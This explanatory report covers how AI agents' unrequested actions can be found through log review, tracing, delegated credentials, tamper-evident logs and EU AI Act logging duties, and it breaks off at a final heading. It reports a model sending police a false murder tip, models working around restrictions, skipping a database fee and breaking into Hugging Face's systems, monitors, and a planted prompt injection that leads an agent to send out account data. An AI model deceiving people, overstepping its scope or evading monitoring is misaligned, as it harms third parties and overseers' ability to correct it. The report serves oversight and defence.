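# Detecting Unrequested Actions by AI Agents Through Log Review

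## What counts as an unrequested action, and why it can go unnoticed

An AI agent is a language model with access to outside software, which lets it carry out a task in steps, such as browsing websites, running commands, editing records or sending email. It can also do things nobody asked for, and often nobody notices at the time. Log review is the search for such actions afterwards, in the records left by the agent and the systems around it. Accountants, fraud investigators and hospital privacy officers have long done similar work on the actions of people. AI developers adopted log review on a large scale in 2026, after several incidents in which their agents acted on real systems unrelated to their tasks.

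One of those incidents took place in Philadelphia on July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., when Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the city's police department collects tips on open homicide cases. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and asked the police to make contact, although it had seen nobody. The page did not contain a description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model also gave no name or contact details, so the police could not have followed up, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

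Anthropic disclosed on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that one of its models had deceived the police without being told to. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the report's description of the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." The instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they "did not rule out form submissions."

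These limits did not clearly rule out the tip. Each one covers a harm that its writer had foreseen, such as spending money or breaking something. A tip form requires no login, payment or personal data, and sending it deletes nothing. On a page whose main interactive feature is a form, "perform an example task" also points fairly directly to filling in the form. Only the ban on destructive submissions might have covered the tip, and people read "destructive" differently. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) contrasts the tip with the ban in its title, while Anthropic stressed the gap in the instructions.

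Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and on October 7 told the police, who had not known about it. Officers then searched the website's tip records and confirmed that the submission had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable." Anthropic's logs and the website's records had both contained the tip since the night it was sent, but for ten weeks nobody had a reason to check them.

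### The vocabulary of log review

A tool call is one instruction from the agent to outside software, such as to run a command, send an email or submit a form. A transcript is the full record of one agent run, including the agent's instructions, the text the model writes to itself before acting, the tool calls and their results. Post hoc review means examining transcripts after the agent has acted, while live blocking means checking each action before it takes effect.

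A company can block an agent's actions as they happen and also review transcripts afterward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated classifier meant to flag attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic separately ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent tests to check for escapes that had already happened.

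Live blocking can prevent harm, but a blocker has to judge an action using only the run so far, and its designers have to know roughly what to look for. After the October disclosures, Anthropic said that new tooling blocked every case in its report (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). That is useful, but the company already knew about those cases, most of them because of a post hoc review that it had begun in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened.

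Suppose a company has 1,000 agent runs on file and 10 of them contain an unrequested action, a prevalence of 1%. A monitor, meaning an automated reviewer that reads the transcripts, flags 20 runs, and 8 of them prove to be real cases. Its precision, the share of flags that are real cases, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Checking the 20 flagged runs is enough to calculate precision but not recall, because the two cases the monitor missed are among the 980 runs that nobody has read.

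Measured rates of unrequested actions vary widely with the setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model), according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's documentation. The two rates are not directly comparable because they concern different models and conditions, and a run can contain many completions. The lower figure also counts only what the monitoring caught. If it caught only half the cases,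 and every flag was correct, the true rate was twice as high.

### Four cases that look alike in a log

In this report, a request is whatever a person or organization asked the agent to do, including standing instructions and limits. Its scope is the systems, data and kinds of action it permits, either explicitly or by reasonable implication. An unrequested action is one that was neither requested nor needed to complete the task.

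Suppose a manager asks an agent to book a train to Boston for a Tuesday meeting and to spend no more than $100. If the agent buys a $140 ticket, it has taken a forbidden action, because it broke a limit the manager set. If it buys a suitable ticket and then cancels the manager's hotel room, reasoning that the last train home makes the room unnecessary, it has taken an extra action, which the manager neither requested nor prohibited. If it books the train for Wednesday, it has made a mistake in doing what the manager requested. If it opens the manager's calendar to see when the meeting starts, it has taken an implied step, which the manager didn't spell out but would have expected.

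The forbidden purchase and the canceled hotel room are unrequested actions, but the Wednesday ticket and the look at the calendar are not. The request accounts for the ticket, even though the agent carried it out badly. In a log, all four can look the same, each appearing as a tool call under valid credentials followed by a reply that the call succeeded. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs the request as well as the log, and some idea of what the requester would have taken for granted.

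Steps that a request implies but does not state are the hardest to classify. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its October report to what it calls "persistence," in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. To count as necessary, a step must be needed for the task and also fall within the scope of the request. If need alone were enough, every workaround of this kind would count as necessary, and hardly any action would be unrequested. An agent that can finish only by leaving that scope should stop and report that it could not finish.

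Under this definition, the Philadelphia tip is an unrequested action, even though the request, read literally, let the model invent tasks and perform them. Scope includes what a request reasonably implies, and nobody who asks for example tasks on webpages means to include false witness statements in murder cases. Whether the tip was forbidden or merely extra depends on how broadly "destructive" is read. A separate incident in the same Anthropic report looks more clearly like a forbidden action. In that case, according to Fortune, a model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission."

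Extra actions are the hardest of the four to detect. A reviewer can search for forbidden actions by looking for breaches of the rule, such as by listing every purchase above $100, and sometimes the software enforces the rule itself and records an error. Mistakes are usually noticed because somebody is waiting for the result. A manager who needs to travel on Tuesday will notice a ticket for Wednesday. An extra action breaks no written rule that a search could use, the software that receives the call accepts it, and nobody is waiting for the result. The agent then reports the task as complete, which may be true. The manager has a ticket to Boston, but will learn about the hotel room only on arrival, if at all.

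### METR's catalogue of incidents

The most systematic public list of cases is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a research organization that tests the capabilities of AI agents and the risks they pose. As of June 13, 2026, it listed 44 incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests of models that developers had shared with it, 21 from the system cards that Anthropic publishes to report on its new models, and 3 from a blog post by OpenAI. Companies contributed the other 2 anonymously.

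METR (2026) scores every incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or using resources not meant for it. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user or choosing a method because it was less likely to be detected. Each scale has four tiers, corresponding to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behavior within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active human investigation or an attempted shutdown. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier.

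METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if someone had applied it.

This is only somewhat encouraging for log review, because METR compiled its list from incidents that people had found, and they found them because evidence survived. An agent that had successfully wiped its logs would be unlikely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

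The selection is uneven in other ways too. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but the catalogue includes only the 18 that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Nearly half of the list comes from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Because it looked for agents that knowingly acted against a user's clear intention, its criterion fits forbidden actions better than extra ones, and the Philadelphia tip might not qualify.

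The catalogue is therefore a good guide to the forms unrequested actions take, but not to how often they occur. Its published count does not seem to have changed since June. It was still 44 in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written after OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Other counts are far larger. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. None of these figures measures prevalence, because people post the transcripts that surprised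 them and an episode under investigation may turn out not to be a real incident.

### From developers' tests to ordinary deployments

Many of the documented cases come from developers' tests and internal use of their own models. METR believes most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents occurred during real use, but developers wrote nearly all of those documents. What do such cases imply for a business whose agent handles its invoices?

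The rates seen in testing, at least, should not carry over to ordinary use, because testers put agents in unusual situations, sometimes with the safeguards off. A 21% rate in a hacking exercise is weak evidence of the rate among agents that process invoices. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company considered such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out an attack.

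The cases in the October report are harder to dismiss because they arose in the kinds of jobs that businesses give to agents. A Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), emphasizes that these were web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledges that people give agents vague tasks every day. It described the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, and Stan notes that nobody processed the 20 incomplete visa applications that its agents filed on a State Department form. The company nevertheless switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

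Developers can also review more of their agents' past work than most of their customers can. Anthropic had kept the transcript of the July 18 run and had a review under way, but it still took ten weeks to find the tip. A company that keeps only its agent's final messages could not have found it. Outsiders sometimes notice agents at work without knowing whose they are. *Incident Investigations*, from Transluce, a research group that studies AI behavior, lists a possible case of agents searching newspaper archives through a third-party website, with both the model and its operator unknown. The scarcity of reports from ordinary businesses is therefore weak evidence that their agents do only what people ask, because reports would be scarce if unrequested actions were rare, but also if hardly anyone had the records to find them.

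## What to record so that an action can be traced to a request

A reviewer who finds a canceled hotel booking in a log has to find out whether anyone asked for the cancellation. NHIMG's *AI agent audit logs need identity scope and delegation context*, a guide from an industry site, recommends recording who started the session, which agent ran it, what the agent was authorized to do, its exact tool calls and their results, and whether a person approved the action. That covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it leaves out the request in the requester's own words and the resulting change as recorded by the system where it happened.

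The table below is a complete log entry for the hotel cancellation in the Boston train example. In this version of the example, the travel agent passed part of the job to a sub-agent, a second agent that it started itself.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request, verbatim | "Book me a train to Boston for Tuesday's meeting. Don't spend more than $100." | Whether anyone asked for the cancellation |
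| Standing instructions | Travel rules, version 12: "Use the company travel account. Never book first class." | Whether a general rule allowed or prohibited it |
| Requester | M. Ortiz, sales manager | Whom to ask what the request meant |
| Agent and model | travel-agent 3.2, running example-model 2026-10-01 | Which other runs might have the same fault |
| Run and parent run | Run 5521-b, a sub-agent that run 5521 started with the instruction "Check the itinerary and fix any problems" | How the action connects to the manager's request |
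| Tool call and arguments | cancel_booking, reservation H-20417 | Which booking the agent canceled |
| Result | "Canceled. No refund due." | Whether the call appeared to succeed |
| Approval | None requested, none given | Whether somebody agreed to it during the run |
| Time | December 3, 2026, 15:42:07 UTC | What came before it, and which entries in other logs match it |
| Change made | Hotel's booking system: H-20417 went from "confirmed" to "canceled" at 15:42:08 UTC | Whether the reported result was true |

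The log has to contain the request verbatim because a summary can hide an unrequested action. If the agent had logged the manager's message as "arrange Boston trip," canceling an unneeded hotel room would look like part of the job. Standing instructions need a version number because companies revise them, and a reviewer in March has to judge a December action by the rules in force in December.

The link to the parent run matters because the sub-agent arguably did what it was told. The parent agent's instruction to "fix any problems" went beyond anything the manager had asked for. A reviewer who read only run 5521-b would see a reasonable correction to an itinerary.

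Oversight can also lapse when agents start other agents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the risk report Anthropic published in August, describes an employee whose AI use the company was not monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting new agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. The problem was discovered because the agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident.

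The last field is worth recording because the tool's result is only the message that the agent received. In the Philadelphia case, only the police website's own records showed that the tip had gone to spam.

### Traces and spans

Software engineers faced a similar problem well before AI agents. A single click on a shopping site can set off work in dozens of programs, and when something goes wrong, engineers need to know which click caused which work. They record each operation as a span, which holds a name, a start and end time, an outcome and a set of labeled values called attributes. A span also holds the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. All the spans that descend from one starting span, together with that span, form a trace, which software can display as a tree.

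OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a tutorial from an open-source project that sets common formats for these records, shows a trace from a coding assistant. One span covers the whole run, and beneath it are spans for each call to the language model and each tool call. In the same format, the Boston trip would look roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent travel-agent            (run 5521)
├── chat
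├── execute_tool search_trains
├── execute_tool book_train
└── invoke_agent itinerary-check     (run 5521-b)
    ├── chat
    └── execute_tool cancel_booking
```

A reviewer can follow the cancellation up the tree to the run the manager started. The settings determine whether the trace also contains the manager's words.

OpenTelemetry publishes "semantic conventions," agreed names for attributes, so that one search can work on logs from different products. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has attributes for an agent's name, version and identifier, the conversation it belongs to, the model, and the amount of text going in and out. For tool calls, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires little more than the type of operation. It recommends adding the tool's name and an identifier for the call, but makes the arguments and the result opt-in.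 Standing instructions, user messages and model outputs are also opt-in, and the conventions advise software makers not to capture them by default.

With default settings, the log of the hotel cancellation would show that an agent called a tool named cancel_booking at 15:42:07 and that the call returned no error. It would not show which booking the agent canceled or anything the manager had written. VS Code Copilot, the coding assistant in the tutorial, has separate settings for exporting traces and for capturing their content. The agent and tool spans also have no standard attribute for the requester or for an approval, so a company has to add its own.

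Sampling can also discard the record of an unrequested action. Engineers looking for slow pages often keep only a fraction of their traces, which is enough to find a common fault. But an unrequested action may occur in one run out of a thousand, and a company that keeps a random 1% of its traces has a 99% chance of discarding that run. The conventions partly allow for this by describing an optional hook that sends instructions, inputs and outputs to separate storage. OpenTelemetry recommends that the hook run whether or not the trace is in the sample.

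The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now contains only a notice that they have moved to a separate repository. They moved in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure. As of August 21, the new repository labeled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. Attribute names can therefore still change, so a saved search may stop finding anything after a software update. Wang advises companies to pin the version they use and test it against their own tools.

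### Inside the agent, at a gateway or in an independent log

The agent's own software is the natural place to start logging, because it has the request, the standing instructions, any available reasoning text and the link between a sub-agent and its parent. But it records only what passes through it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command can bypass this kind of logging. For example, the log may show that the agent ran a script, but not what the script did. An agent that can write files on the same machine may also be able to edit the log.

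A gateway is a program that passes calls between the agent and its tools. If it runs on a separate machine, the agent cannot easily alter its records, and one gateway can cover many agents. NVIDIA's OpenShell works similarly. It logs every outbound connection an agent attempts, with the destination, the program responsible and whether the gateway allowed it, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026). It also keeps a history of the rules in force, which helps a reviewer judge an action by the rules that applied at the time.

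A gateway log with only those connection fields would have shown that an agent had contacted PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, but not that it had submitted a tip. A gateway that handles the tool calls can also record their arguments. Wang notes that it will still miss planning and tool use inside the agent's own application, and any call that bypasses the gateway.

Independent logs are records that the agent does not control, such as those of a database, a payment service or the hotel's booking system. They are the best evidence of what changed, and they include actions that the agent's own software failed to log. *System logs* (2026), a blog post by the security software company Netwrix, recommends monitoring files and settings directly, because this detects a change whether a person, a script or an agent made it. Netwrix sells software that does this, but the reasoning is sound. But independent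 logs seldom include the reason for an action. The hotel's system would show that a room was canceled, but not the manager's message. When another organization owns the system, a company may also have to request the records, which it can do only if it knows there is something to ask about.

A company that can set up only one of these should probably start with logging in the agent's software, because a reviewer needs the request to compare actions with. For actions that move money or change important records, the company needs an independent log too. The two logs are much easier to combine if they share an identifier. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, include a method for passing the trace's identifier with each call. If the receiving system stores that identifier, a reviewer can look up the matching entry directly.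 Otherwise, the reviewer has to match entries by time and content.

### How AgentSight links a model's words to a computer's actions

AgentSight, an open-source tool that Zheng and colleagues built, does this matching automatically on a single computer. It uses eBPF to record from outside the agent's software. eBPF lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the core of the operating system and observe events there.

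AgentSight collects two streams of data. The first contains the prompts and the model's replies. These are encrypted on the network, so AgentSight captures them with a probe attached to the encryption library on the agent's computer, where the text is still readable. The second stream comes from other probes, which record when a program starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. A busy computer produces too many of these events to keep, so a filter discards any that don't come from the agent's process or its descendants.

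AgentSight then links the two streams using three clues: whether the agent's process started the program that acted, whether the action fell within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model, and whether content such as a file name or web address appears in both the reply and the action. For example, if the model writes a command that opens salaries.csv, and a program that the agent started opens that file 200 milliseconds later, the tool connects them. A second language model reads the combined record and assesses whether the actions fit the task.

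In one test, the researchers told a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which caused the agent to send a system file containing account information to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. The test shows that the method can work, but a single planted attack is not enough to estimate recall or precision.

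AgentSight slowed the agent slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed three programming tasks with the coding agent Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, analyzing a code repository took 132.33 seconds instead of 127.98 (3.4% longer), writing code took 23.64 instead of 22.54 (4.9%), and compiling a repository took 92.72 instead of 92.40 (0.4%). The average slowdown was 2.9%, consistent with the paper's stated overhead of less than 3%, but two of the three tasks exceeded that figure. With so few runs, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

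AgentSight's design limits what it can trace. If an agent schedules a script to run overnight, the operating system's scheduler may start it, and the script would then be outside both the agent's family of processes and the half-second window. When an agent cancels a hotel room, the change takes place on the hotel's computers. AgentSight could record the model's decision and the connection to the hotel, but confirming the cancellation would still require the hotel's own log.

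### When an agent acts under a person's account

If the travel agent signs in to the hotel's website with the manager's password and cancels a room, the hotel's log will show that the manager, M. Ortiz, canceled it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own actions. The manager may get blamed for something the agent did, and a person who has done something improper can plausibly blame the agent.

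Reviewers cannot reliably tell later from behavior alone whether an action came from an agent or an ordinary script. Agents act quickly, retry failed commands almost at once and produce many log entries, but Netwrix points out that ordinary automated scripts do too. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used an AI model to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 logged actions. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible.

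The remedy is to give the agent its own identity. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to use separate agent identities with only the permissions that the automated work requires, and lists reusing a person's credentials as a common mistake. A separate identity lets a reviewer see in the log which actions the agent took, but the reviewer also needs to know which person it was acting for.

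Delegated credentials can record both the person and the agent acting for them. Many online services control access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account on another service without knowing the password. The program instead presents a token, a string of characters that stands for a set of permissions. According to *AI Identity* (2026), if OAuth 2.0 is applied to agents without modification, the agent either reuses the person's token, which is impersonation, or gets a permanent key with overly broad permissions. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a protocol for getting a new token that supports delegation as well as impersonation.

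In the delegated version, the agent sends its own credential and the manager's token to an authorization server. The server issues a new token that names the manager in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field. The agent presents this token to the hotel, whose software can check both identities and log them, in effect, as "M. Ortiz, through travel-agent 3.2."

Many older services cannot read such a token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests placing a gateway in front of them to exchange the token for the simple key that each service accepts. The gateway can also log the person and the agent separately, although the service's own log will still show only the key.

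*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the person digitally sign a delegation token that refers to both the person's and the agent's identity. The token can also carry logging addresses, which outside services could use to record what the agent does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent work, describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out permitted operations for the agent. This also helps with logging, because it is harder for an agent to use the hotel password without leaving a record if it never holds the password.

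Actions by sub-agents remain awkward to trace. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different types of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers jobs that pass through several agents in turn. Token exchange allows a token to list earlier actors, but has no common rules for preserving and checking that list from one exchange to the next. The second draft defines six ways to do this, some of which do not disclose the full chain. Until services adopt a standard of this kind, a company has to record the chain in its own traces.

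Even a perfect delegated token shows only that the manager authorized the agent to use the travel account, and that permission may cover both booking and canceling. If it does, the log would show who canceled the room, but a reviewer would still need the manager's message to learn that nobody had asked for the cancellation.

### Making later edits visible

A log is weaker evidence if somebody could have changed it after it was written. Cryptographic hashes can reveal such changes. A hash function turns any data into a short, fixed-length string called its hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing even one character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second piece of data with the same hash as the first.

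A hash chain applies this to a whole log:

1. The logging software hashes the first entry: h₁ = H(entry 1).
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together: h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2).
3. It continues in the same way, so that hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n). Every hash depends on all the entries before it.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the control of whoever keeps the log, such as an auditor.
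5. To check the log, a reviewer recalculates the hashes from the first entry onward and compares the result with the auditor's copy.

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and somebody changes "cancel_booking" to "view_booking" in the third. This changes h₃, which changes h₄, and so on up to h₁₀₀₀, which no longer matches the auditor's copy. Step 4 is essential because, without an outside copy, the person who edited the entry could recalculate the hashes from h₃ onward and the log would look consistent. For the same reason, the chain does not protect entries written since the last hash went to the auditor.

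Checking a chain this way means reading the log from the beginning, but a Merkle tree lets a reviewer check one entry alone. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, checking entry 3 requires the entry itself and three hashes: that of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Hashing entry 3 and combining the result with those three hashes in order should give the root that the auditor holds. In a log of a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. An outside investigator can therefore verify an entry about one customer without reading entries about anybody else.

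Neither method can reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the agent cancels a room through a script that bypasses the logging software, the chain will be intact but will not include the cancellation. Hashes also cannot expose an entry that was false when it was written. If the agent cancels a booking but reports "viewed booking", the chain will preserve the false report. Comparing the log with an independent one can reveal both problems.

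For most companies, missing records are probably a more pressing problem than altered ones. METR's catalogue contains no case of an agent successfully erasing its logs, but companies sometimes switch off logging by accident.

### The logging gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

Anthropic disclosed one such failure in its August 2026 risk report. The company pays contractors to provide human feedback by conversing with its models and rating their answers. Automated classifiers are supposed to block conversations that could help somebody build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access then and generated around 133 million exchanges.

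The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms." An organization might reasonably let trusted testers past a filter, but it then has more reason to record what the filter would have stopped, because nothing else is checking.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could review them later. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent in the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations with both legitimate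 and potentially dangerous uses.

The danger in this case was misuse by people, but the same fault could also hide unrequested actions by agents. An empty list of flags looks the same whether nothing has happened or nothing is being recorded. One simple precaution is to perform a harmless action that should raise a flag, regularly and on every platform, and check that it appears in the log. Another is an alert for any platform whose count of flags or entries drops to zero. Anthropic concluded that similar undiscovered gaps are now more likely. thezvi quotes the company's plan to collect logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI analyze them.

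### Privacy and storage cost

Although full records are useful, the OpenTelemetry conventions leave them off by default. OpenTelemetry gives cost, regulation and access as reasons. Prompts and outputs are often large and often sensitive, and engineers who monitor a system's speed usually don't need to read what customers wrote to it.

For text transcripts, cost is the weaker objection. If a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and each produces a megabyte of transcript, it accumulates 10 gigabytes a day, or 3,650 gigabytes a year. Keeping that year's transcripts in plain storage would cost $73 a month, assuming a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Services that index logs for fast searching usually charge much more, and agents that work from screenshots produce far more data. But a company can keep full transcripts in cheap storage and send only the short, structured spans to the expensive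 service.

Privacy is a harder problem. A travel agent's transcripts contain people's movements, a medical office's contain diagnoses, and tool arguments sometimes include passwords. A log of everything an agent has read attracts thieves and tempts curious employees.

Recording less can remove evidence that a reviewer needs. If a company keeps full details only for actions that change something, such as payments and deletions, it will have little evidence about an agent that read personnel files it had no reason to open. Removing names and account numbers before storage helps protect privacy, but a reviewer may need an identifier such as a reservation number to find out whose room the agent canceled. The software can safely mask passwords and access keys, though, because a reviewer hardly ever needs them.

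A better compromise for most companies is to record the full content but store it separately from the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems when volume or sensitivity is a concern, with separate access controls on the content and only a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then work with the spans, and a reviewer opens the content only when an action needs explaining. Wang advises companies to decide in advance which systems may capture full content, what they filter out, how long they keep it and who may retrieve it. Companies can't delete the content before any legally required retention period ends.

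Separate storage also works well with a hash chain. If the chain contains only a hash of each transcript, the company can delete a transcript when its retention period ends without breaking the chain. The company should add a random value to each transcript before hashing it, and delete that value along with the transcript. Otherwise, someone with the chain could work out short entries, such as phone numbers, by hashing every possibility until one matched.

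## What laws and proposals require agent logs to contain

A company can comply with most logging laws and still be unable to tell which of its agent's actions nobody requested. These laws generally require a record of what a system did, and some require somebody to examine it, but few require the company to keep the instructions the agent was given. The clearest exception is an old US rule that requires stockbrokers to keep a record of the instructions they receive.

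### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and law enforcement, and certain products and safety components that need an outside safety assessment. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd.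 Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to rank 200 applicants, and the agent also emails rejections to the bottom 50. A careful provider would log the emails because they affect people's access to work. Many products also record inputs, which would include the recruiter's message, but Article 12 does not explicitly require this. A log with 50 entries reading "email sent" could plausibly comply, even though a reviewer could not tell from it that the recruiter had asked only for a ranking.

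*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the law more strictly, arguing that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or weak oversight. If regulators accepted that reading, the company would need a record of what the recruiter had delegated to the agent. The argument has some force, since it is hard to monitor a system's operation without knowing what people asked it to do. But it relies on the article's purposes, and a company that wanted to keep fewer records could point to the article's wording.

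Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. If the recruiting agent runs on a vendor's servers, the employer may control few or none of the logs, so it should negotiate a right to copies in advance.

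Transcripts kept for six months would still have been available when Anthropic found the Philadelphia murder tip, 72 days later. But the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms for about a year. A company that kept transcripts for only six months and discovered a gap like that at the end of the year could have reviewed only half of the period.

The Act does not explicitly require anybody to read the logs. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a system's operation according to the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions call for regular log review, the deployer must do it. If they mention only a dashboard of error rates, a deployer could mistake 50 unrequested rejection emails for good performance because they were delivered without errors.

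### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category. An agent has to meet the high-risk rules only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. The travel agent that canceled the manager's hotel room almost certainly would not qualify. When the Commission was preparing its proposal, one estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

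General-purpose agents may be harder to keep out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for comment, a system is high-risk if its provider markets it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A business that takes an agent not classed as high-risk and changes its intended purpose to screening job applicants may itself take on a provider's duties. The guidelines also treat several connected systems as one if each influences the decision, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). An agent that only gathers data for a hiring system could therefore fall under the logging duties. The guidelines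 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July from their original start date of August 2, 2026, which still appears in many guides. They now start on December 2, 2027, for systems in the listed sensitive areas and on August 2, 2028, for systems covered through product-safety law. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

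Under the amendments, a system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. A recruiting agent that a vendor first sold in November 2027 could therefore operate without a compliant log for some time. However, agents change often, and replacing the underlying model might end the exemption. The amendments also let the Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for AI in regulated products where sector law protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify those cases.

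### The unfinished logging standards

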